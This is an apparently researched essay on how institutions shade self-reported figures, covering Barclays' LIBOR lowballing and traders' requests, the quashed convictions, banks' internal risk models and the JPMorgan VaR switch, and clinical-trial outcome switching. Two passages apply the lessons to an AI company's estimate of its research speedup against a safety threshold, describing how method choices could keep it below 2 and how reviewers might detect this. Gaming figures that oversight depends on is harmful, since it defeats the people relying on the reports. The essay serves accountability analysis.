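Lowballing meant submitting a borrowing rate below the true one to make the bank look financially sound. Anyone with access to a financial data service could see each bank's submissions every day. When the financial crisis began in 2007, commentators read a high submission as a sign that other banks did not trust the bank that made it.

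Neither case involved a regulatory threshold. The lowballing banks feared that if they submitted a high rate, the market would infer that they were short of money, which could frighten off lenders and cause a real shortage. They therefore tried to stay below the rates that the rest of the panel submitted that day. On September 3, 2007, Bloomberg asked in an article what was happening at Barclays, whose three-month submissions in sterling, euros and dollars were the highest of any bank. A manager later told the submitters that Barclays should not "stick its head above the parapet".

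The two motives could conflict within one bank. That same September, while senior managers worried about high submissions, a submitter said on the phone that Barclays' traders stood to gain a couple of million dollars for each basis point that three-month LIBOR rose.

They also affected the published rate differently. Between September 2007 and the end of 2008, Barclays' three-month dollar submission was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time. If a bank would have been the highest at 5.50% and is still the highest after submitting 5.45% instead, it looks better but the average does not change. LIBOR comes out too low when many banks do this, and Barclays believed that the others were understating their rates by more than it was.

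### What investigators found at Barclays

On June 27, 2012, the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The same day, the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), ordered it to pay $200 million for both the trading requests and the lowballing.

The FSA counted at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009, 58 for EURIBOR (a similar rate for the euro) and 26 for yen LIBOR. A message asking for one rate to go up and another down counted as two requests. At least 14 traders made requests, and they did so openly. One would shout across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the rate moved the other way. In February 2006, the dollar traders sent requests on 16 of the 20 days when Barclays made submissions.

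The FSA then compared the requests with what Barclays submitted. Barclays' submissions were consistent with about 70% of 111 dollar requests, inconsistent with 14%, and unclear for the rest. They were consistent with 86% of 42 EURIBOR requests. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, since rates move on most days. But the FSA also looked at where Barclays ranked in the panel. On February 14, 2006, three banks submitted a lower three-month dollar rate than Barclays. The next day a trader asked for an unchanged or lower figure, and no bank submitted a lower rate than Barclays. A day later, Barclays' submission again matched the published rate. The messages are stronger evidence than these comparisons. One submitter responded to a request by setting a calendar reminder to lower the three-month dollar rate.

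Barclays' traders also approached traders at other banks at least 63 times, and 56 of those approaches were about EURIBOR. A single bank had less influence on that rate because its panel had at least 40 banks. One trader said "the trick is you must not do this alone" after what he saw as a success in March 2007.

The FSA dated the lowballing from September 2007 to May 2009. On November 29, 2007, Barclays saw one-month dollars offered at 5.60%. Its submitter wanted to submit 5.50%, which would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank's submission, but he was overruled on a conference call and Barclays submitted 5.30%. Barclays also submitted a rate that differed from an actual transaction. In September 2008, days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, a submitter told his manager that he had borrowed one-month money at 4.75%, and then agreed to submit 4.50%.

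In December 2007, a Barclays submitter protested to a manager in writing. He said that he would have submitted about 5.45% rather than 5.30% if the choice had been his, and that Barclays and the rest of the panel risked being seen to contribute "patently false rates". Two days later, the bank's compliance staff told the FSA about a vague concern over other banks' submissions, but did not mention that managers were overruling the bank's own submitter. The following March, the FSA asked what Barclays was paying for one-year funds, which was a matter of fact rather than opinion. Barclays wrongly said that it was paying LIBOR, although the submitter had meant to say LIBOR plus 20 basis points.

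### Looking for manipulation from outside

Economists had no access to these messages when they first examined LIBOR, but they could compare it with other signs of what banks paid to borrow, such as the price of insurance against a bank's default. LIBOR diverged from these measures from 2007, but the gap was hard to interpret. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) lists several reasons why LIBOR would have diverged from other rates even if every bank had been honest: hardly anyone was lending for longer than overnight, rates changed quickly after 11:00, and loans of different sizes carried different interest rates. It also notes that the Bank for International Settlements in March 2008 and the International Monetary Fund that October both discussed the gap without concluding that banks were lowballing.

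Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Michael Kraten and colleagues reached a similar result in *Libor Manipulation?*, first circulated in 2008. They found some odd individual submissions but no sign of material manipulation of one-month dollar LIBOR. This is compatible with what the FSA later found at Barclays, because they were testing for an effect on the published rate, and one bank misstating its submission by a basis point or two hardly moves that rate.

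In *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* (2010), Connan Snider and Thomas Youle looked for a more specific sign of shading. A bank that wants a lower rate gets the full effect by going down to the fourth-lowest submission, as in the example above, and going further only makes it more conspicuous. So if banks were shading for profit, their submissions should cluster near that cut-off, and Snider and Youle found that they did. They also found that submissions did not closely follow the price of default insurance. As with other bunching, the clustering could have an innocent explanation. Banks could see each other's figures from the day before, and an unsure submitter might honestly stay close to them. This explains the clustering, but it explains less well why it occurred at the cut-off.

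In 2012, Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared LIBOR with better data, namely the rates banks bid for loans from the Federal Reserve and the rates on loans inferred from payment records. LIBOR broadly followed both but was often lower during the crisis, and they thought misreporting was one possible explanation.

The widest study is *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (2019), in which Priyank Gandhi, Benjamin Golez and colleagues used submissions from 2001 to 2012. They estimated how much each bank stood to gain or lose from LIBOR by looking at how its share price moved with the rate, and found that banks' submissions tended to lean in the profitable direction. They also found weaker evidence that banks were trying to look creditworthy. The profit-seeking pattern was stronger among banks that regulators later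 punished, and it disappeared after the investigations got underway in 2010. An estimate based on share prices is crude, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the pattern to stop then.

In a March 2013 statement, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, said that authorities in every country had discovered the traders' requests only as a by-product of enquiries into lowballing. The FSA's auditors had searched 17 million of its records from 2007 to 2009 and read about 97,000 documents. They found 26 communications that referred directly to lowballing, most of them from spring 2008, and none that referred to traders.

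Lowballing was easier to notice because many banks did it, which opened a gap that journalists could see and that Barclays itself complained about. A shift of one or two basis points, up one day and down the next, was hidden by ordinary variation, and the evidence for it was in private messages that nobody outside the banks had asked to read. Turner said that better whistleblowing procedures, more accountability for senior managers and a stronger duty on firms to report suspicious conduct might do more than closer supervision. The FSA's statement added that a regulator can't have supervisors in every dealing room.

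### The Hayes and Palombo judgment

Prosecutors in Britain also charged individual traders. In August 2015 a jury convicted Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS and Citigroup, of conspiracy to defraud over LIBOR, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, later cut to 11. Carlo Palombo of Barclays got four years in 2019 over EURIBOR. Hayes admitted that he had tried to get submitters to choose numbers that helped his trading, but said he had only asked for numbers within the range at which the bank could really have borrowed. The trial judge ruled out that defence by telling the jury that a submission that took any account of commercial advantage could not in law be a genuine answer to the LIBOR question.

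In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. The court's summary, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), explains that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and that submitters usually had to pick one figure from a range of rates that would all have been true answers. An opinion is false or misleading only if the person giving it does not hold it, and whether a submitter held it is a question of fact for the jury. Jurors might well infer from a trader's influence that the figure was not genuine, but a judge may not tell them that they must.

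The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not find that the two men were innocent, or that favouring one's own trades was acceptable. The finance magazine IFR reported that the Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted the cases, decided against a retrial because it would not be in the public interest.

On October 7, 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees. Their trials had the same fault, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026), and the Serious Fraud Office did not oppose the appeals. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar of Deutsche Bank, who had pleaded guilty but argued that he did so on a mistaken view of the law (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's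 rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). The court said it would give its reasons later. ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) counts nine convictions and 11 acquittals from the whole investigation, so courts had now quashed eight of the nine.

One Barclays submitter told the FSA that he had moved his figures by a basis point or two to please the traders, but thought the bank could still have borrowed at the rates he gave. Under the Supreme Court's test, a jury might accept those rates as his genuine opinion. The submitter who wrote that he should be posting 91 and was going for 90 would find that harder to argue. The lowballing looks hardest to defend, because in November 2007 Barclays submitted 5.30% when the person responsible for the estimate thought the rate should be 5.50%. But most of the prosecutions arose from the traders'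 requests, and so did the convictions that were overturned. The judgment did not affect the banks' fines, because the FSA had punished Barclays for falling below proper standards of market conduct, which does not require a false statement.

### From estimates to transactions

After the Barclays fine, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director at the FSA, to review LIBOR. His report of September 2012 recommended keeping the rate but reforming it. He argued that so many contracts depended on LIBOR that a rushed replacement could cause financial instability and many lawsuits. Most of the firms he consulted also wanted to keep it.

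Wheatley's ten-point plan was meant to tie the estimates to evidence. Banks were to support their submissions with records of actual loans, keep those records, and have outside auditors examine the process. LIBOR was to end for currencies and loan lengths with too few loans to check against. A new administrator would replace the BBA and look for suspicious submissions. Submitting to LIBOR would become a regulated activity for the first time. The government accepted the whole plan, and Parliament made it a crime to make misleading statements in setting a benchmark. The new rules took effect in April 2013, and the number of daily rates later fell from 150 to 35.

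Wheatley also proposed withholding each bank's submissions for three months, so that a high figure would no longer set off rumours about the bank. The delay gives banks less reason to lowball and makes it harder for traders at different banks to check whether the others have kept to an agreement. But it also delays outside scrutiny, and most of the statistical work on LIBOR depended on seeing individual submissions.

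The reforms could make banks more careful, but they could not bring back the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Banks had borrowed much less from each other without collateral since the crisis. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then led the FSA's successor, described one LIBOR rate for which about a dozen banks submitted figures every working day, though together they had made only 15 loans of the right kind in all of 2016. The banks were uncomfortable giving opinions on a market that barely existed, especially now that a wrong opinion could lead to prosecution. Bailey announced that the regulator would stop pressing them to submit figures after 2021.

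Most LIBOR rates ended that December. The last panel, for dollars, stopped in June 2023, and the administrator published a few rates by formula for old contracts until September 2024. In the United States the main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans secured by government bonds, worth more than a trillion dollars on a typical day. The Bank of England calculates a similar rate for sterling from overnight loans that have no collateral. EURIBOR is still in use, as LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025) notes, though its panel banks now have to base their submissions on transactions where they can.

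The change had a drawback, because the new rates measure something different from LIBOR. LIBOR included the risk that a bank would fail within three months or a year, whereas an overnight loan against government bonds carries almost no risk that the lender will lose money. Old dollar contracts that moved from three-month LIBOR to SOFR therefore had to add a fixed margin of about 0.26 percentage points. Traders can also stage transactions to influence a rate. Barclays' traders sometimes encouraged colleagues to bid for cash at rates that might sway other banks' submissions. But in a market the size of SOFR's, that would take a great deal of money, and every trade would leave a record.

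A company's estimate of its own research speedup also depends on judgement. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how fast progress would have been without AI, and there is no record of that, just as there was no record of the interest on a loan that Barclays never took out. A company's analysts might conclude from benchmark scores, and perhaps from staff estimates, that any figure between 1.8 and 2.2 is defensible. By the Supreme Court's reasoning, a reported 1.9 would then not be a false statement as long as the analysts really believed it, even if someone was pleased that it came out below 2. To find out whether they did believe it, an investigator would need the kind of evidence that the FSA got from Barclays, such as the number the analysts would have given without interference and messages from anyone who asked them to change it. A company that wanted to be believed could publish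 the whole range and have its analysts record their best estimate before managers see it.

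## How banks chose the models that set their own risk weights

A LIBOR submitter could change a figure in seconds at a colleague's request. The figures that banks report on the risk of their loans come from statistical models. Banks still build these models themselves, but they have to document them, test them and submit them to their supervisor for approval, which makes crude interference harder.

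Model discretion is a firm's freedom to choose among methods that its supervisor would accept. A firm can use it to bias a figure by repeatedly choosing methods that push the figure in the same direction. Each choice is then approved and documented, and none has to be wrong on its own.

Suppose that 3.0%, 1.5%, 0.7%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.3% of a bank's business borrowers defaulted in seven successive years, an average of 1%. If the bank tightened its lending standards after the second year, it could argue that the first two years are no longer relevant and use the average of the other five, which is 0.5%. An economist might defend either number. Under international banking rules, using 0.5% instead of 1% reduces the capital the bank needs for each of these loans by about a quarter.

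### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money. If borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are safe until the capital runs out. The bank can lend its capital like any other money, but capital generally costs more than deposits or debt. Banks therefore tend to want less of it than regulators do.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimum:

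capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Each asset counts in the bottom of the fraction as its value multiplied by a risk weight. A bank must hold 8 million of capital against a loan of 100 million if the weight is 100%, and 4 million if it is 50%. A bank can therefore raise its ratio by adding capital, making safer loans, or lowering its estimate of how risky its existing loans are.

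The first Basel agreement, in 1988, fixed a handful of risk weights, and nearly every company loan got 100%. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, because those loans earned more interest but required the same capital. The second agreement, Basel II, let banks with approved internal models use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Other banks used the standardised approach, in which weights were fixed or based on outside credit ratings.

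### The risk-weight formula

For a loan to a company, the IRB formula is

*K* = *LGD* × [*N*((*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*] × *m*

risk weight = 12.5 × *K*

where

- *K* is the capital required per unit lent. The factor 12.5 is 1/8%, so that 8% of the risk-weighted amount equals *K*.
- *PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
- *LGD* (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
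- *N* is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and *G* is its inverse.
- *R* is the correlation between borrowers, meaning how far they get into trouble together. It equals 0.12 + 0.12 × *e*^(−50 × *PD*), so it is higher for safer companies.
- *m* adjusts for the loan's remaining life *M* in years. It equals (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*), with *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)².

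The term with *N* is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts *PD* because the bank is supposed to cover ordinary losses from its provisions and income, and the rest from capital.

Under the simpler "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates only *PD*, and Basel II sets *LGD* at 45% and *M* at 2.5 years for an ordinary unsecured loan. The two averages from the example then give:

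| | *PD* = 1% | *PD* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation *R* | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Defaults in the very bad year | 14.03% | 9.77% |
| Loss beyond the expected one | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment *m* | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital *K* | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |

Both risk weights agree with the table of illustrative weights that the Basel Committee published with Basel II. For every 100 million lent, the lower estimate cuts required capital from 7.39 million to 5.57 million, a saving of 1.82 million. Alternatively, the bank could keep the 7.39 million and lend about 133 million. (Basel II also multiplied IRB results by 1.06, which makes the saving 1.93 million.)

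The curve is steepest for the safest borrowers. Halving *PD* from 2% to 1% lowers the risk weight by 20%, but halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers it by 34%. A bank that wanted to save capital would gain most from optimistic estimates for its safest borrowers, who default so rarely that the estimates are hard to disprove.

### German loans to the same companies

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's credit register, which records nearly all large loans in the country. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45, generally the largest, applied to use the IRB approach when Basel II took effect in 2007. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over up to five years. In the meantime, each bank estimated *PD* both for loans where the estimate set its capital requirement and for loans where it had no effect on capital. *PD* describes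 the company, not the loan, so two banks that lend to the same company should estimate about the same *PD*.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimate of the probability of default (*PD*) was 22 to 29% lower when it counted towards capital. These lower estimates were also below the actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, the average *PD* of loans under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach was 1.8%, while between 2.1 and 3.0% of the borrowers defaulted each year. For loans still waiting for IRB approval, the average *PD* was 2.6%, and between 1.9 and 2.6% of the borrowers defaulted each year.

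Behn and colleagues then sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported *PD*:

| Reported *PD* | Actual defaults relative to reported *PD* | Capital per €100 unsecured, from reported *PD* | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | about 9 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

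If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more. About €24 billion of that came from the group with the lowest reported *PD*.

The financial crisis does not seem to explain why the IRB estimates were too low. A model built on good years will be too optimistic when a recession arrives, but the waiting loans went through the same recession at the same banks, and their estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The IRB estimates were still too low in 2012, well into the recovery. A weaker ability to identify risky borrowers does not seem to explain it either. Banks had to start with their better models, and the IRB models were better at telling which borrowers would default, even though they predicted too few defaults overall.

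Interest rates suggest that the banks knew the IRB loans were riskier. They charged 8.8% on average for IRB loans and 7.9% for the others, and the gap remained for loans to the same company in the same year. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them for a small part of the sample from repayment patterns and company accounts. Market power can also affect rates, but a bank would not normally charge more for loans it thought were safer.

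The banks do not seem to have rewritten old estimates, since an existing loan's *PD* did not change significantly when the loan moved to the IRB approach. The bias was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Part of a rating depends on judgement, such as how good a company's managers are, and loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions once these raised the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues compare the effect to Goodhart's law and stress that their findings are not about outright fraud.

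Banks with less capital to spare reported lower *PD*s for the same company, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital. The largest banks reported somewhat higher *PD*s, which fits that explanation less well, although they may have had easier ways to reduce their capital requirements.

### Banks with little capital

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved the banks' models, risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of total assets, which raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 points without any new capital. Some decline was expected because the Basel Committee had set capital requirements slightly lower under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach than under the standardised one, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it.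 That would not explain why the decline was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where each supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee.

The banks that later failed provide stronger evidence. Before failure, reported risk rose at banks that had not adopted the IRB approach but not at those that had. It fell at the IRB banks that were weakly capitalised.

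Neither study shows which modelling choices lowered the banks' reported risk. For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova went through the financial reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019 and recorded by hand how each bank modelled trading losses. Banks measure trading risk by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that they should exceed on only one day in 100. The rules let them simulate possible losses with random scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation) or replay past market movements. They must use at least one year of past data and may use more.

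By the most cautious estimates, using Monte Carlo simulation was associated with a 10% higher VaR, and using more than the minimum amount of data with a 50% higher VaR. Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to make these conservative choices. Outside periods of high volatility, the looser models did not produce errors often enough to trigger penalties. But historical simulation is also cheaper and easier to explain than Monte Carlo, so a bank short of money could prefer it for reasons unrelated to capital rules. The study covers only 17 banks, so its evidence is weaker than the evidence from German loans, but it shows how much one approved modeling choice can change reported risk.

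### How much of the variation is real

Defenders of internal models reply that risk weights are supposed to differ. A bank that lends against houses in a rich country should report less risk than one that finances start-ups, and identical weights would be a sign of failure. The Basel Committee gave this argument good support in July 2013, when it attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average credit risk weights to differences in their assets.

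The rest is sizeable. When the Committee had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical borrowers, it found that differences in modelling could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within 1 point. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite a similar exercise by Britain's FSA in 2010, which also produced a wide range of results. Real differences in risk cannot explain disagreement about the same borrowers, nor can they explain the German results, because Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year.

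The reply also covers only the differences between banks. If every bank estimated *PD* at half its true value, those differences might all reflect real differences in risk, and every capital ratio would still be too high. Only a comparison with later defaults would reveal the error, and in Germany defaults were higher than the banks had estimated. So most of the differences between banks may well be real, while the estimates are too low overall and furthest off at thinly capitalised banks.

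### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. A London team in the office traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies default. In January 2012, the office exceeded its internal VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Senior managers approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit.

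At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model. Its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the office back within its limit without selling anything. By the end of March, the face value of the team's portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

Work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the breach. The office had reasonable grounds for replacing the old model, since it thought that model overstated its risk and new Basel rules were coming. But JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, and that the reviewers may have missed flaws as a result. The new model ran on spreadsheets into which someone had to copy data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had meant to use their average, which probably halved the measured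 volatility.

In April 2012 JPMorgan published a first-quarter average value-at-risk (VaR) of $67 million for its chief investment office. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the bank's main regulator had received notices of both the VaR limit breach and the new model and had not questioned them. JPMorgan paid four regulators $920 million in 2013 over the affair.

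JPMorgan had set the limit itself, so the bank was shading a figure it used to restrain itself. The managers who approved the new model may have believed in it, and the spreadsheet error looks like an accident. The timing is harder to explain away, because the bank had both models available to compare and hurried the change while the old one was showing a breach.

### Colliard's "hidden model"

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) cites the JPMorgan episode as an example of a broader problem. It distinguishes two reasons a bank's risk estimate may be too low. One is model risk, where the bank uses the best model it has but that model is wrong. The other is what Colliard calls the "hidden model" problem, where the bank knows which model is right, or at least better, but reports a more favourable one.

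He points out that banks' responses to incentives can help distinguish the hidden-model explanation from honest mistakes. An optimistic model becomes more profitable when demand for loans rises or regulators tighten capital requirements. Under the hidden-model explanation, more banks should then adopt one, whereas honest mistakes should not depend on either change. The findings on weakly capitalised banks fit the hidden-model explanation, since a shortage of capital has no obvious effect on statisticians' honest mistakes.

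The distinction matters because the usual remedy, a leverage ratio, suits only one of the two cases. A leverage ratio requires a bank to have capital worth a fixed share of its total assets, whatever their risk. The Basel minimum is 3%, in Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity), compared with 6% of risk-weighted assets. A rule that does not use models makes sense if all models are unreliable, but Colliard argues that it constrains the wrong banks when the problem is hidden models.

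Suppose two banks each have 100 billion of assets, ignoring the extra buffers that real banks need. The first makes safe loans and honestly reports an average risk weight of 30%. That would require 1.8 billion of Tier 1 capital, but the leverage ratio requires 3 billion. If the bank has only 1.8 billion and cannot easily raise more, it must shrink to 60 billion of assets. The second bank's true average risk weight is 80%, but it reports 60%, which lowers its requirement from 4.8 billion to 3.6 billion. Both figures are above 3 billion, so the leverage ratio doesn't constrain it. Because the first bank lends less, interest rates on loans rise, and the second bank earns more on the loans its optimistic model allows, which gives other risky banks a stronger reason to copy it.

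The argument depends on banks having a fixed amount of equity and on the safe ones being unable to get round the leverage ratio. It still leaves the ratio useful as protection against honest errors, which do occur. Banks can also make their leverage ratio look better by shrinking their balance sheets for a few days around the reporting date. An earlier model by the economist Jürg Blum favoured combining penalties with a leverage ratio. Colliard attributes the difference to Blum's assumption that there are only two types of bank. In that case, a leverage ratio has the same effect as making requirements less sensitive to what banks report. With many types, Colliard prefers less sensitive requirements.

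The main remedy in the published version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019), is for supervisors to audit banks' models. Making capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk reduces the number of audits needed. Colliard adds that a national supervisor may knowingly tolerate biased models that an international supervisor would not.

### Penalties after a back-test

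A back-test compares past estimates with what later happened, and since the 1990s the Basel rules have attached a penalty to one for trading risk. The supervisor counts the days in the past 250 on which the bank's loss exceeded its VaR. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 of them. Up to four, the bank multiplies its VaR by 3 to get its capital requirement. With five the multiplier rises to 3.4, and with ten or more it reaches 4. (These are the original multipliers. Later rules have kept the same idea.)

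If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its VaR by 12% will have losses above that figure on 2% of days instead of 1%. It then has a 44% chance of having four or fewer such days and avoiding any penalty. If it has five, the higher multiplier almost exactly cancels what it saved by understating its VaR. An honest bank has an 11% chance of having five or more by bad luck. So the test catches large understatements fairly reliably and small ones about half the time, and the penalties are mild.

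They can also backfire. Mariathasan and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, which found that banks underreported their trading risk when one more breach would have brought extra scrutiny. These banks apparently valued the immediate saving in capital more than avoiding the breach, which a higher VaR would have made less likely.

Loans are much harder to back-test than trades. A trading desk produces 250 results a year, while an estimate of a one-year *PD* produces one. If a bank reports a *PD* of 0.5% for 200 companies, it predicts one default a year. If the true *PD* is 1%, there is still a 40% chance that no more than one company will default. That assumes the companies default independently, but they tend to default together, so the supervisor can learn even less from a single good year.

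Colliard describes a deeper limit on penalties. Two models may give similar estimates for ordinary years and differ only about catastrophes. The supervisor then learns that a bank chose the optimistic model only after a catastrophe, when the bank has failed and cannot pay a penalty. In theory, a government could promise to rescue only those failing banks that had reported their risks conservatively. If that is not feasible, it has to require enough capital that every bank could still pay the penalty, or reward banks for reporting high risks. Most governments would probably find it hard to defend either the selective rescue or the reward.

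### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's latest reforms, agreed in 2017, limit how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The reforms also cut the assumed *LGD* for most unsecured company loans to 40%.

With this *LGD*, the loan from the earlier example has a weight of 82.1% at a *PD* of 1% and 61.9% at 0.5%. The standardised weight for a company without a credit rating is normally 100%. If the bank had only loans like this one, the floor would raise its average weight from 61.9% to 72.5%, and the optimistic estimate would save it 0.76 million per 100 million lent instead of 1.61 million. The floor would not affect a bank that used optimistic estimates to lower its weights from 95% to 75%, but it would raise the weights of a bank whose loans really deserved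 50%. Colliard argued in *Rational blinders*, an earlier version of his paper, that when floors bind on some banks, others may turn to optimistic models, the same objection he made to leverage ratios.

The three main jurisdictions have adopted the reforms at different speeds. The EU has applied all of them except the trading-risk rules since January 1, 2025, with the output floor rising in steps until 2030, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments*. It postponed the trading rules to January 2027 because other countries were late and European banks feared a disadvantage. The Commission has since adopted a multiplier for banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules. Unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, the multiplier will return those requirements to their old level for three years, even after the output floor is applied, as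 Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains. The EU here resembles Colliard's national supervisor, who is lenient with domestic banks because foreign ones might otherwise take their business.

Britain's version of Basel 3.1 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its new approach to internal models for trading risk follows a year later, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). Until then, banks can keep using the models they have permission for. The Bank of England's *PS1/26* (2026) cites a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights as one reason for the reform. In November 2026 the Bank proposed lowering the main capital requirement for large banks by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut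 to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). That would change how much capital a given risk weight requires, but banks would still have an incentive to understate the weight.

The United States has gone furthest in limiting reliance on banks' own models. Its largest banks already calculate their capital requirements using both their own models and the standardised approach, and must use the more binding result, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. An optimistic credit model therefore cannot take them below the standardised figure. In March 2026 regulators proposed to drop both the double calculation and the approaches based on internal models (Orrick, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, but only desk by desk and with a supervisor's approval, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The rules were not yet final at the start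 of December, but Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the month. The proposal would stop American banks from using their models to shade their credit risk weights, but it would also deprive regulators of any real information those models provided about borrowers.

Estimating a speedup involves many choices like those banks make in their models, including which benchmarks to include, how to weight them, what curve to fit, how to treat outliers, and how much a unit of extra labour adds to progress. If the fairest estimate is 2.3, and four of these choices each have an alternative that lowers the result by 5%, taking all four alternatives gives 1.87. A reviewer who examined them one by one might accept every one. The reviewer would learn more by asking how many of the choices lowered the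 figure, whether the company fixed its method before seeing the results, and whether it changed the method when the old one was about to cross the threshold, as JPMorgan did. Back-testing would help only a little, because a company produces so few estimates. The German interest rates suggest another check. A company that reports a speedup of 1.9 also has to plan its hiring, computing budget and release dates, and a reviewer could ask what speedup it assumed in those plans.

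## How clinical trials changed their outcomes after seeing results

A bank's supervisor seldom knows which other models the bank tried before submitting one. In medicine, by contrast, researchers who test a drug are expected to publish a plan before they enrol the first patient, so that anyone can later compare the plan with the results.

The plan lists the trial's outcomes, the measurements researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year or blood pressure after six months. Researchers judge whether the trial succeeded by its primary outcome (there may be two or three), and secondary outcomes help them interpret the result. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those in the plan without saying so. Researchers can drop an outcome, add one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or report the same measurement taken at a different time.

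Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome. A laboratory test may prove unreliable, or too few patients may have heart attacks for a meaningful comparison. CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, allow changes after a trial has begun if researchers declare and explain them in the report. Dropping a primary outcome therefore counts as outcome switching here if researchers do it silently, even for a good reason, but not if they report the change and explain it.

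Public registries hold the dated plans. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and since 2005 the leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrols. US law allows registration up to 21 days after a trial starts. Violations can bring fines of over $10,000 a day, but *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) reports only four notices of non-compliance and no fines by April 2023.

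### Ten outcomes and one false positive

By convention, a result is statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 5%, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. If researchers test ten independent outcomes, the chance that none of them is significant is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so the chance of at least one false positive is

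1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

Half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one false sign of benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome. This chance is lower in real trials because outcomes are not independent. For example, patients whose blood pressure falls also tend to have fewer strokes. Choosing among time points and subgroups of patients raises the chance again.

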